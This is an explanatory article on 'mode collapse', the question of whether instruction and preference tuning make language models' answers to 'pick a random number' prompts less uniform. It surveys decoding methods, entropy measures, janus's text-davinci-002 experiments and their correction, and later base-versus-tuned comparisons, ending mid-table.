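# Does preference fine-tuning make language models less random? Mode collapse and the "pick a random number" experiments

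## What does it mean for a language model to be random?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Separate software then draws from those probabilities to produce text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as models of this kind, and their developers then train them further, in part on judgements about which of two answers is better. This training makes the models far more useful, but it may also make their answers less varied. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, a chat model tends to answer 7 much more often than one time in ten, while the untuned model it was built from usually spreads its answers more evenly. Many researchers and users call this narrowing "mode collapse" and attribute it to training on human preferences. The network itself contains no randomness, so it helps to know where the randomness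 in a model's answer comes from before judging that explanation.

### The model and the sampler

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The number 7 is usually one token; 17 is one token in some models and two in others. For every token in its vocabulary the network outputs a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it. If a model writes 17 as two tokens, then

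P(17) = P("1") × P("7" after "1") × P(stop after "17").

Without the last factor, the answers 1 and 17 would overlap, because "17" begins with "1". In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated these products for every integer in ranges as large as 1 to 100, for 18 lines of open-weight models. This gave the models' answer distributions without sampling.

A language model gives the same probabilities for the same prompt every time, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) calls neural language models "not inherently generative" because a decoding method has to use those probabilities to pick a token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token, so it returns the same number on every request, even if the model gives many numbers similar probabilities.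 The answers vary only when the decoder samples, which means drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

Developers seldom sample from the full distribution because doing so tends to make long texts incoherent. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Searching for a highly probable continuation made the model repeat the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. The researchers attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, whose combined probability is high enough that sampling from them eventually makes a text incoherent.

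"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling. The decoder keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to sum to 1, and draws from that set. The set is larger when more continuations are plausible. A simpler rule, top-k, always keeps the same number of tokens.

Temperature works differently: it removes nothing and reshapes everything. The decoder divides each logit u by a number t before applying softmax:

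P(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

A temperature of t = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, approaching greedy decoding as t nears zero, and a higher one flattens it. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still lists temperature among the most common decoding strategies and notes that users typically find a good value by trial and error.

### Measuring the spread

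Suppose a model is asked for a number from 1 to 10, and it gives 7 a probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine numbers 0.05. Suppose also that each number is a single token and the model never replies with anything else. The mode of this distribution is its most likely answer, 7. We can learn little about the distribution from the mode alone, since 7 would also be the mode if its probability were 0.11 and the other nine numbers were equally likely.

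Total variation distance compares the whole distribution with a target, here the uniform distribution, which gives each of N numbers a probability of 1/N:

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

The number 7 has 0.45 more probability than it would in a uniform distribution, and the other nine numbers have 0.05 less each, for a total of 0.45. Half the sum of the excess and the shortfall is 0.45, so 45 percent of the probability would have to move to make the distribution uniform. The largest possible value is 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 for ten numbers, which a model reaches by always giving the same answer.

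Entropy measures spread without reference to a target:

H = −Σ P(n) ln P(n)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The example has an entropy of 1.68 nats, against a maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, for a uniform choice among ten numbers. Since e^1.68 is a little over 5, the model is about as unpredictable as a fair choice among five numbers. Two distributions can be equally far from uniform but have different entropies. A model that gave five numbers a probability of 0.19 each and the other five 0.01 each would also be 0.45 from uniform, but its entropy would be higher, at 1.81 nats, because no single number is far more likely than all the others.

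Changing the decoder changes both measures without changing the model. Dividing the logits by a temperature t is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling, so a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, and a temperature of 0.5 squares it.

| Decoder setting | P(7) | Each other number | Distance from uniform | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
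| Temperature 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.68 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 2.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.053 for eight, 0 for one | 0.48 | 1.56 |

Even at temperature 2, the model is more than three times as likely to pick 7 as any other number. Raising the temperature has even less effect when a model is nearly certain. If 7 started at 0.991 and the others at 0.001 each, temperature 2 would lower the probability of 7 only to 0.78.

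At temperature 1, very little of the concentration in real models comes from the decoder. Ansari compared distributions over 1 to 30 with and without top-p at 0.95, in 49 combinations of model and prompt format. The truncation added a median of 0.035 to the distance from uniform and never more than 0.082. Lower temperatures can have a much larger effect. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the most likely number had a probability of 0.358 at temperature 1 and 0.579 at temperature 0.7. Adding top-p at 0.95 at the lower temperature raised that probability to 0.799 and left only 5 of the 30 integers possible. On a second machine with a different number format, the same settings gave 0.683 and left 11. Anyone who tallies answers from a chat product without knowing its decoder settings therefore can't separate the model's effect from the sampler's.

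Tallies also make a distribution look less uniform than it is. In 100 draws from a fair generator over 1 to 100, an average of about 37 numbers never come up, and the measured distance from uniform is about 0.37 even though the true distance is zero. A distance measured from a small sample is meaningful only when compared with the distance a fair generator would produce in the same number of draws.

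When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the decoder samples the reasoning too, which adds another source of randomness. The final number can differ between runs even if each line of reasoning makes one number nearly certain. Ansari measured the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. With it on, Qwen3-0.6B almost always began its reply with the marker that opens the reasoning, so a number had practically no chance of being the first token.

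### From many writers to one assistant

Pretraining produces the base model by training it to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a thousand writers pick a number in indistinguishable contexts and 200 of them write 7, the best prediction for 7 is 0.2. A model that gave 7 a higher probability would lose more on the other 800 cases than it gained on those 200. The base model thus imitates a population of writers, and the spread in its answers comes from the differences among theirs. That spread need not be uniform, because people have favourite numbers.

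Predicting a web page is also a different task from helping a user. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed this out about OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and described the procedure that most later chat models adapted. They hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, who first wrote examples of good answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on such examples, and the dataset for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but the model now learns to imitate a few dozen people all writing as the same helpful assistant, instead of the many people who write on the web.

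Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. The language model then answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise the scores. This stage adjusts the model's probabilities to increase reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, so they no longer estimate how often writers would give an answer. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the preferences of one specific group,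 mostly their labelers and themselves.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result by training the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The pairs need not come from people, so "human feedback" is now a somewhat imprecise name for all preference fine-tuning. For one part of the DPO data behind Olmo 3, a recent family of open models, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write 125,000 chosen answers and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected ones, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

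Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method replaces the reward model with a deterministic rule (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), such as a program that tests whether a mathematics answer is correct or whether a reply obeys a formatting instruction. In one common variant, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes, the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the mean of a group and makes above-average answers more likely. A request for a random number has no correct answer to check, so any effect of this stage on such requests has to be a side effect of training on other tasks.

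Picturing the base model as a crowd and the tuned model as one person is useful but a little too simple for current models, because a base model's training can already include assistant-style data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then "midtrained" on 100 billion more. The developers deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version may understate how much assistant-style data changes the spread of answers.

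### Mode collapse and model collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other, a generator that turns random noise into an image and a discriminator that estimates whether an image is real or generated. They warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many noise inputs to the same image. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats the name as a synonym for mode collapse. It describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, with images that share colours or textures, or show the same dog from several angles. In a toy experiment, the data formed several separate clusters, which are the modes of the distribution. The generator covered one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to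 reject it.

Writers on language models borrowed the term "mode collapse" for a loss of variety after post-training. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern Branwen's website, applies it to chat models that drift into rhyme when asked for unrhymed poetry, to the sameness of chatbot prose, and to the inability to produce random numbers. The symptoms are similar, but language models learn to predict tokens without a discriminator and lose variety after pretraining, whereas the image generators failed while first learning their data. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit representation of the generator's distribution as a drawback of their method. A language model computes its distribution at every step, so researchers can measure the collapse directly.

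Model collapse is a different problem from mode collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term for the decay that occurs when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Rare content disappears first, and in the late stage the distribution bears little resemblance to the original. Chance alone can cause this. If a new model is trained to match exactly the frequencies in 20 answers from the worked example above, any given number other than 7 has a 36 percent chance of being absent from those answers, and once absent it can never return. If each later model is trained the same way on 20 answers from the one before, eventually only one number survives. That number is 7 with probability 0.55, and each other number with probability 0.05.

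Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned each generation of a small language model on text from the one before. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data, but the damage was minor when they mixed in a random 10 percent of it at each generation. Later studies, reviewed in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), found that letting real and synthetic data accumulate prevents complete collapse. The two phenomena can worsen each other. In the image experiments of *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), mode collapse was present in the first generation and grew worse when further generations trained on its output. But a single round of post-training can be enough to make a chat model always answer 7.

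### Three questions under one name

Even within language models, people use "mode collapse" for findings that answer different questions.

One question is about concentration, or how unevenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers to a single prompt. The number experiments test this, and when the list of answers is short, total variation distance and entropy describe it almost completely.

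Another sense of randomness concerns the variety of longer texts, such as stories or essays, which can't be inferred from how concentrated a model's short answers are. Suppose a model writes a 300-token story and gives its most likely token a probability of 0.95 at every step. The chance that the sampler picks the most likely token every time is about one in five million, so two stories will almost never match word for word. They may still share a plot, a tone and a heroine's name. Researchers who study longer texts must decide whether to count differences in wording or in content, and neither count can be converted into a distance from uniform. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies this kind of variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3 from different points in training. Repetition within a single text, which concerned Holtzman and colleagues, is a separate matter.

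Another sense of randomness is control, meaning whether a model can produce a distribution that the user asks for, such as a fair die or a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The same formula for distance applies, with the requested probabilities in place of 1/N. If a user asked for 7 with a probability of 0.55 and an equal chance for each of the other numbers, the lopsided model of the worked example would match the request perfectly, while a model that always stayed uniform would miss by 0.45. An even spread on "pick a number" is therefore no evidence that a model can produce a requested distribution. The form of the test can also affect the results. When a model writes ten numbers in one reply, its later choices can depend on the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeats. In ten separate conversations, it starts afresh each time. Zhao and colleagues, cited by Ansari, tested 11 models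 on 15 target distributions and got different results from the two procedures.

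## Where did the claim that RLHF causes mode collapse come from?

The claim comes in large part from experiments that janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI alignment startup Conjecture, published in 2022. The experiments compared an untuned OpenAI model with a tuned one that almost everyone wrongly believed OpenAI had trained with RLHF. When OpenAI later released a model that it had trained with RLHF, that model's random numbers looked more like the untuned model's, and researchers began to argue about whether RLHF caused mode collapse at all.

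### The favourite numbers of text-davinci-002

Scott Alexander gave an early account of the number test in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. When asked for a random number, an older version of GPT-3 sometimes failed to give one, but in a different way each time. A newer version, which Alexander called InstructGPT, gave 63 a probability of 36 percent, and usually chose 66 when it did not choose 63. Rewording the prompt changed its favourite number. Both models ran at the same temperature, so Alexander attributed the change to training on human feedback. He also noticed that the newer model picked 63 more than 36 percent of the time. A temperature below 1 would cause this, and chance could too if there were few draws.

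Janus published a fuller set of observations in November 2022 in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose original title ended with "due to RLHF". It mainly compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and then began the reply with "Ok, the integer is", so that the next token would be the number. Janus read the probabilities from OpenAI's interface instead of tallying answers, so sampling did not affect the comparison. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

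With other prompts, text-davinci-002's most likely number was different, usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10 to 70 percent. A uniform choice among 101 integers would give each one slightly less than 1 percent, so even the lowest of these probabilities was about ten times too high. Small changes in wording usually didn't change the most likely number but did reorder the numbers below it.

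A model that imitates people should share their favourite numbers, which could explain an uneven distribution. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which a speaker reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 still preferred the highest number, and a commenter who tried a six-sided die found that the model gave 6 a probability of more than 73 percent.

The result reversed when janus had the models continue a Python interpreter session in which a program was about to print a random number. There, text-davinci-002 had a flatter distribution than davinci. The same code inside a chat format worked much less well. Janus also found that questions and instructions, the formats closest to the tuning data, were very likely to cause a collapse. Sharpening all the model's predictions uniformly, as a lower temperature does, would have narrowed the Python answers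 too, so the tuning must have been more selective.

### "Are bugs real?"

The number test was one of several examples. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it kept replying, in nearly the same words, that the question had no one answer. It often gave each successive token a probability above 99 percent. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the replies became nonsense before they strayed far from the template. Janus then rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue with its most likely token at each step. After most of these edits, the text returned to the conclusion that each individual must decide whether bugs are real, once word for word. Janus called such endpoints "attractors".

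A commenter who measured the probabilities of the reply's first word found a less extreme result. The reply began with "Yes" 38 percent of the time and with "There", which usually led to the evasive template, 36 percent of the time. Another reader, who confirmed the figure for the template, had guessed about 90 percent from janus's post. Replies that began "Bugs are real" made up another 12 percent. The three openings together accounted for 86 percent of the probability, so the replies were still concentrated, but about half of them gave a plain and correct answer. Asking for a clear and concise reply raised the share of straightforward answers above 95 percent.

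Concentration is also easier to defend on a factual question. As another commenter pointed out, developers want an assistant to give its best answer every time, not to sample from all the answers people might give. A request for a random number has no best answer, so a strong preference for 97 is harder to explain as good behaviour.

Janus did have examples that involved reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus about a model that the company had accidentally trained much too hard to produce positive sentiment, using a reward from a sentiment model. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, it ended the current story with a section break and began a new one about a wedding. This shows that reinforcement learning can cause mode collapse, but it doesn't show that the amount used in a commercial chat model does.

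### The correction

Later that month, janus announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that several credible sources had told them OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected them. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF. Only a sidenote in an OpenAI blog post mentioned that the models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method".

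People were still arguing about the documentation in February 2025, when *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accused OpenAI of deceiving researchers. One reply disputed that the company had explicitly lied, but agreed that the documentation was easy to misread and that OpenAI had done little to clear up the confusion.

OpenAI eventually described the method in an index of its models and called it FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It used no reward model or reinforcement learning, but human preferences still determined which model-written answers were included. Such selection alone can narrow a distribution. If a model answers a question in ten equally likely ways and labelers give full marks to only two of them, a new model trained on those answers will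 learn only those two. It is less obvious why labelers would have preferred 97 to any other number.

The correction rules out RLHF as the method used on text-davinci-002 itself, but RLHF may still have influenced the model indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, but if some had been through RLHF and already had favourite numbers, supervised training on their answers could have passed the favourites on to text-davinci-002.

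Janus concluded that some other training method could also produce mode collapse, but still thought RLHF could too, because of examples like the wedding parties. People continued to associate mode collapse with RLHF after the correction, although some writers now describe the cause more broadly. Gwern Branwen's essay on mode collapse, for instance, names both instruction tuning and RLHF.

### The test on text-davinci-003

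At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which made a more direct test possible. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained that OpenAI had trained this model with PPO and a reward model. A commenter on janus's post repeated the number prompt with it and judged the distribution to be much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. The die prompt gave no usable result, because the new model put almost no probability on the numbers 1 to 6 and was more likely to continue with an "X" or a blank line to fill in.

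Other researchers at Conjecture then made a wider comparison and argued that RLHF did not appear to cause more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning. They initially used davinci as the base model, then added a later one, code-davinci-002, after commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both tuned models from it. The change probably mattered little for random numbers, since janus had already found that the two base models made very similar predictions.

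| Model | Last known training method | Result on janus's number prompt |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining only | Fairly even, slight preference for 42 |
| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining only | Similar to davinci |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated answers | Strong preference for 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF with PPO | No collapse onto 97 |

The researchers calculated the entropy of each model's next token at the point where a number was due. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only some tokens, so they also calculated the maximum possible entropy by assuming the model spread the remaining probability evenly. They used four prompts, two of which were janus's: a plain question and a conversation with an AI assistant. The other two imitated a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random integer. text-davinci-002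 had collapsed on janus's two prompts, but the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across all four.

The choice of prompts weakens this result. Janus had already found that a Python session flattened the answers of text-davinci-002, so half of the test used a setting where a tuned model was least likely to look different. The researchers tried rewriting the Python and command-line prompts as questions and answers, and their early attempts produced no collapse. Another prompt had seemed to offer stronger evidence because the base model had the lowest entropy of all. But text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer that prompt with a number, and after the researchers switched to code-davinci-002, they no longer saw a case where the base model's entropy was starkly the lowest.

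They also revisited one of janus's stories, an internet anecdote told by a lawyer whom Google's LaMDA chatbot had hired. With text-davinci-002, the lawyer nearly always walked out early in the story. When the researchers gave davinci a similar opening, the lawyer left in six of ten continuations. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, where a base model can look repetitive even if it has many plausible endings, so the result is weak evidence of how varied its stories are at a temperature of 1.

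### Would a KL penalty prevent the collapse?

The Conjecture researchers also had a theoretical reason to doubt that RLHF was the cause. The usual RLHF penalty for drifting is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model P from a reference model Q:

KL = Σ P(n) ln(P(n) / Q(n))

Two distributions with a very small divergence must also have similar entropies. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning seldom penalizes this divergence, so the researchers argued that it could collapse further. They acknowledged that their bound might be too loose to matter in practice.

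If the reference model chooses uniformly among N numbers, the tuned model's KL divergence from it equals ln N minus the tuned model's entropy. Changing a uniform choice among ten numbers into the lopsided one from the previous section, with 7 at 55 percent, produces a divergence of only 0.63 nats. Changing a uniform choice among 101 numbers into answering 97 every time produces a divergence of ln 101, or about 4.6 nats. The KL penalty prevents either change only if it outweighs any reward the change brings, and OpenAI did not disclose the strength of the penalty for text-davinci-003.

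Ouyang and colleagues penalised distance from their supervised model, not from the base model, so this penalty would preserve any narrowing that supervised fine-tuning had already caused. One participant in the discussion noted that the AI developer Anthropic had suggested, in a paper on its own RLHF models, that the penalty might be irrelevant.

### Poems, entropy and calibration

One commenter found the conclusion hard to reconcile with their experience. They had spent several hours asking both tuned models for waka, a form of Japanese verse. They got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even its poetic forms. They ranked davinci as the most diverse overall, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003. On the number prompt, however, text-davinci-002 was the least diverse of the three.

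The commenter thought next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model may have many ways to phrase each sentence and still make every story lead to a wedding party. They suggested comparing whole texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar stories should lie close together. A Conjecture researcher replied that they had tried this but gave up because OpenAI's embedding model placed similar completions far apart.

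The two findings are compatible, because a model can spread its probability over many numbers and still write similar poems. But the evidence from poetry was informal, since the commenter did not report how many poems there were or a fixed set of prompts, and "usable" is a judgement of quality as well as variety. A handful of number prompts could show that RLHF does not always cause a collapse, but not how often it does.

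The commenter also cited a calibration figure in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80 percent probability are correct 80 percent of the time. The figure showed that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but much less so after post-training. A change in accuracy can't easily explain this, since the two versions had almost the same average score on a separate set of multiple-choice exams, 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after. The Conjecture researchers added a note to their post accepting the figure as a case of RLHF lowering entropy.

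The figure had the advantage of comparing a base model with its own tuned version. OpenAI also wrote in its *GPT-4* announcement that it had used the same RLHF process for GPT-3.5, the family that includes text-davinci-003. But calibration concerns questions that have a right answer, and a model that becomes overconfident about history won't necessarily start to favour one of several equally good numbers. OpenAI also showed only the base model and the final one, so the figure can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any supervised fine-tuning before it.

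### Why the dispute needed matched checkpoints

Comparing the GPT-3.5 models could not settle the question either. OpenAI had warned in its index that models trained by the same method might have different training data, and outsiders did not know whether text-davinci-003 had been trained with FeedME before RLHF. A difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could therefore come from the method, the data or the order of the stages. In March 2023, OpenAI moved to end public access to code-davinci-002, the base model needed to repeat the comparison.

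A cleaner test needs matched checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model from before and after each stage of training. Developers of open models have since released many of these. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the calibration of the base model Mistral-7B with that of two fine-tuned versions, one given only supervised fine-tuning and the other given supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

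The researchers attribute this to DPO's training loss, which, unlike the losses used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, does not train the model to match the frequencies in its data. In their experiments the damage occurred at the preference stage, whereas in the number tests on OpenAI's models, the model that collapsed had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tested only one family of models, on questions with correct answers. Later studies, including *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), have compared base and tuned models directly on requests for a random number.

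## Are base models closer to uniform than tuned models when asked for one number?

Two studies have compared base models with tuned versions known to descend from them, which was not possible with OpenAI's early models. One study counted sampled answers from a single family of models, and the other calculated the probability of every possible answer for 15 pairs of small models from five developers. In both, every tuned model was further from uniform than its base model. The base models were not uniform either, and the gap between base and tuned ranged from slight to nearly the maximum possible.

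### One base model and four ways of tuning it

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of each. Meta's own tuned version, Llama-Instruct, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and the developers keep the best for further training. The other three came from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Tulu-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO added DPO, and Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All versions of a given size share the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the differences between them.

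The prompt was "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)." Each of the 11 possible answers should come up about 9 percent of the time. West and Potts sampled from each model until they had 1,500 valid answers, discarding the small fraction of replies that did not follow the instruction. They also drew numbers from Python's random number generator for comparison. With 1,500 draws, a fair generator's results would differ from uniform by about 0.03 in total variation distance, so sampling noise would barely affect the measurement of a strong preference.

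They scored each set of answers with Pearson's chi-squared:

χ² = Σ (O(n) − E)² / E

Here O(n) is the number of times the model answered n, and E is the average number of times a fair generator would give that answer, about 136. A fair generator's counts also vary by chance, so its chi-squared is about 10 rather than 0. Chi-squared squares each number's excess or shortfall, so tripling them all makes it nine times as large but only triples the total variation distance.

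The base models scored clearly worse than the Python generator. The tuned models scored at least roughly ten times worse than the base models, which corresponds to a total variation distance about three times as large if the pattern of deviations stays the same. Tulu-SFT was the least skewed of the tuned models. Llama-Instruct was the most skewed and answered 7 most of the time. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so West and Potts suggested that the preference may begin in the base model and that tuning strengthens it.

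The 70-billion-parameter models, including the base models, were all more skewed than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. This surprised the researchers, since larger models usually do better on tests. But the models also differed in precision, because the researchers ran the small ones at full precision and stored the large ones in an 8-bit format to fit them on four graphics cards.

A tuned model might favour 7 only because its whole distribution is sharper. West and Potts tested this explanation on the smaller models by sampling at temperatures of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. For each tuned model, they chose the lowest one at which its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Every tuned model was still further from uniform than the base model. The higher temperature had mostly moved probability to tokens that weren't valid answers, rather than spreading it more evenly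 across the numbers.

Next-token entropy covers the entire vocabulary, so it can be high even when a model always picks the same number. For example, a model might split its probability between 7 and thousands of stray words. Once the researchers discarded the stray words, only 7 would remain. Matching entropy over the 11 numbers alone would not have been a better test, because entropy over a fixed list measures closeness to uniform, so the two models would have come out about equal by construction. The experiment shows that a temperature high enough to make a tuned model's next token as unpredictable as a base model's can spoil many of its replies and still leave the numbers uneven.

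### Calculating the answers instead of sampling them

Ansari asked each model for a random integer between 1 and N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100, and told it to reply with only the number. Ansari calculated the probability of each number instead of sampling answers, by adding the number to the prompt and multiplying the model's probabilities for each of its tokens and for stopping after it.

Most models have different tokens for "17" and for "17" with a space in front of it, and their probabilities can differ greatly. Which is more likely depends on how the prompt ends. For example, a space normally follows "A:", but a new chat message has no reason to start with one. Ansari added the probabilities of both spellings. Counting only one would have produced plausible probabilities with no sign of the mistake. The total leaves out rarer spellings, such as a "1" followed by a "7" in a model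 that has a single token for 17, and Ansari did not measure their probability.

Leaving out the probability of stopping, or stop factor, can cause a large error. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time begins its reply with "1" 40 percent of the time, but stops there in only one of every 20 of those cases because it usually goes on to write 14 or 17. The probability of the answer 1 is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Without the stop factor, it would appear to be 0.4, 20 times too high.

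What counts as stopping is partly a matter of judgement. Ansari counted line breaks as well as the tokens that end a text or a chat message. A chat model that wrote 17 and then explained its choice on the next line would count as having stopped, but one that wrote "17." with a full stop would not, even though that is an acceptable answer. Excluding line breaks might have changed the results for chat models, but Ansari did not repeat the calculation without them.

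The probabilities of all N numbers add up to the share of valid answers, which is how often the model replies with a bare number in the range and stops. Dividing each number's probability by this share gives the distribution among valid answers, which Ansari compared with uniform. The comparison means little when the share is small, and Ansari left out any model whose share was below 10 percent. This excluded the base version of Mistral-7B, which was only 0.061 from uniform for the range 1 to 30, closer than any model Ansari kept, but gave valid answers only 2.7 percent of the time. The base version of OLMo-2-7B was almost as close, at 0.063, and gave valid answers 99.5 percent of the time.

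This rule removed two of the 17 pairs. One was Mistral-7B, whose tuned version often began with a number but almost never stopped after it. When the range was 1 to 5, its first digit was 3 in about 80 percent of cases, but valid answers made up less than 0.005 percent of its output. The other was Google's gemma-2-2b, which moved from 0.106 to 0.542, in the same direction as the remaining pairs, but valid answers made up only 2.6 percent of the tuned version's output.

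Chat models also tend to write a few words before the number. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-0.6B began with "Sure" in 41 percent of cases, and only 21 percent of its output for the range 1 to 30 was valid answers. To put the number first, Ansari wrote "Answer: " at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. This technique, called prefilling, put the tuned models in much the same position as the base models, whose prompt also ended where an answer should begin.

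Ansari saved the logits, so the same calculation can be repeated for any decoder setting without running the model again. He recalculated the probabilities for greedy decoding and for seven temperatures, each with four truncation settings, making 29 settings in all. Temperature acts on each token separately, so for two-token numbers the program applied it at each position before multiplying the probabilities, rather than once to the total.

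Calculating the probabilities removes sampling error but makes a programming mistake harder to notice. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7. The most common valid answer, 15, made up 58.7 percent of valid answers, compared with a calculated 57.9 percent. The measured distance from uniform was 0.728, compared with a calculated 0.708. Some of that difference is expected, because a limited sample looks less uniform than the distribution it comes from. The agreement is good, but Ansari sampled only one model in one prompt format, and other models divide numbers into tokens differently.

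A second computer with a different number format provided another check. The most likely number was the same on both machines in 96.2 percent of 3,715 comparisons across the decoder settings that involve sampling, and the median distance between their distributions was 0.017. With greedy decoding, the machines gave different numbers in 8 of 125 comparisons. When two numbers have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding returns every time. Not every model ran on both machines, and an error in the program would have affected both.

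### The fifteen pairs

In Ansari's main comparison, which used the range 1 to 30, every tuned model was further from uniform than its base model at a temperature of 1 and without truncation. On this range, a model that always gives the same answer is 0.967 from uniform. The table's last two columns convert Ansari's reported entropy into the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable.

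| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Equivalent options, base | Equivalent options, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 26.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 25.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
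| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 29.2 | 11.1 |
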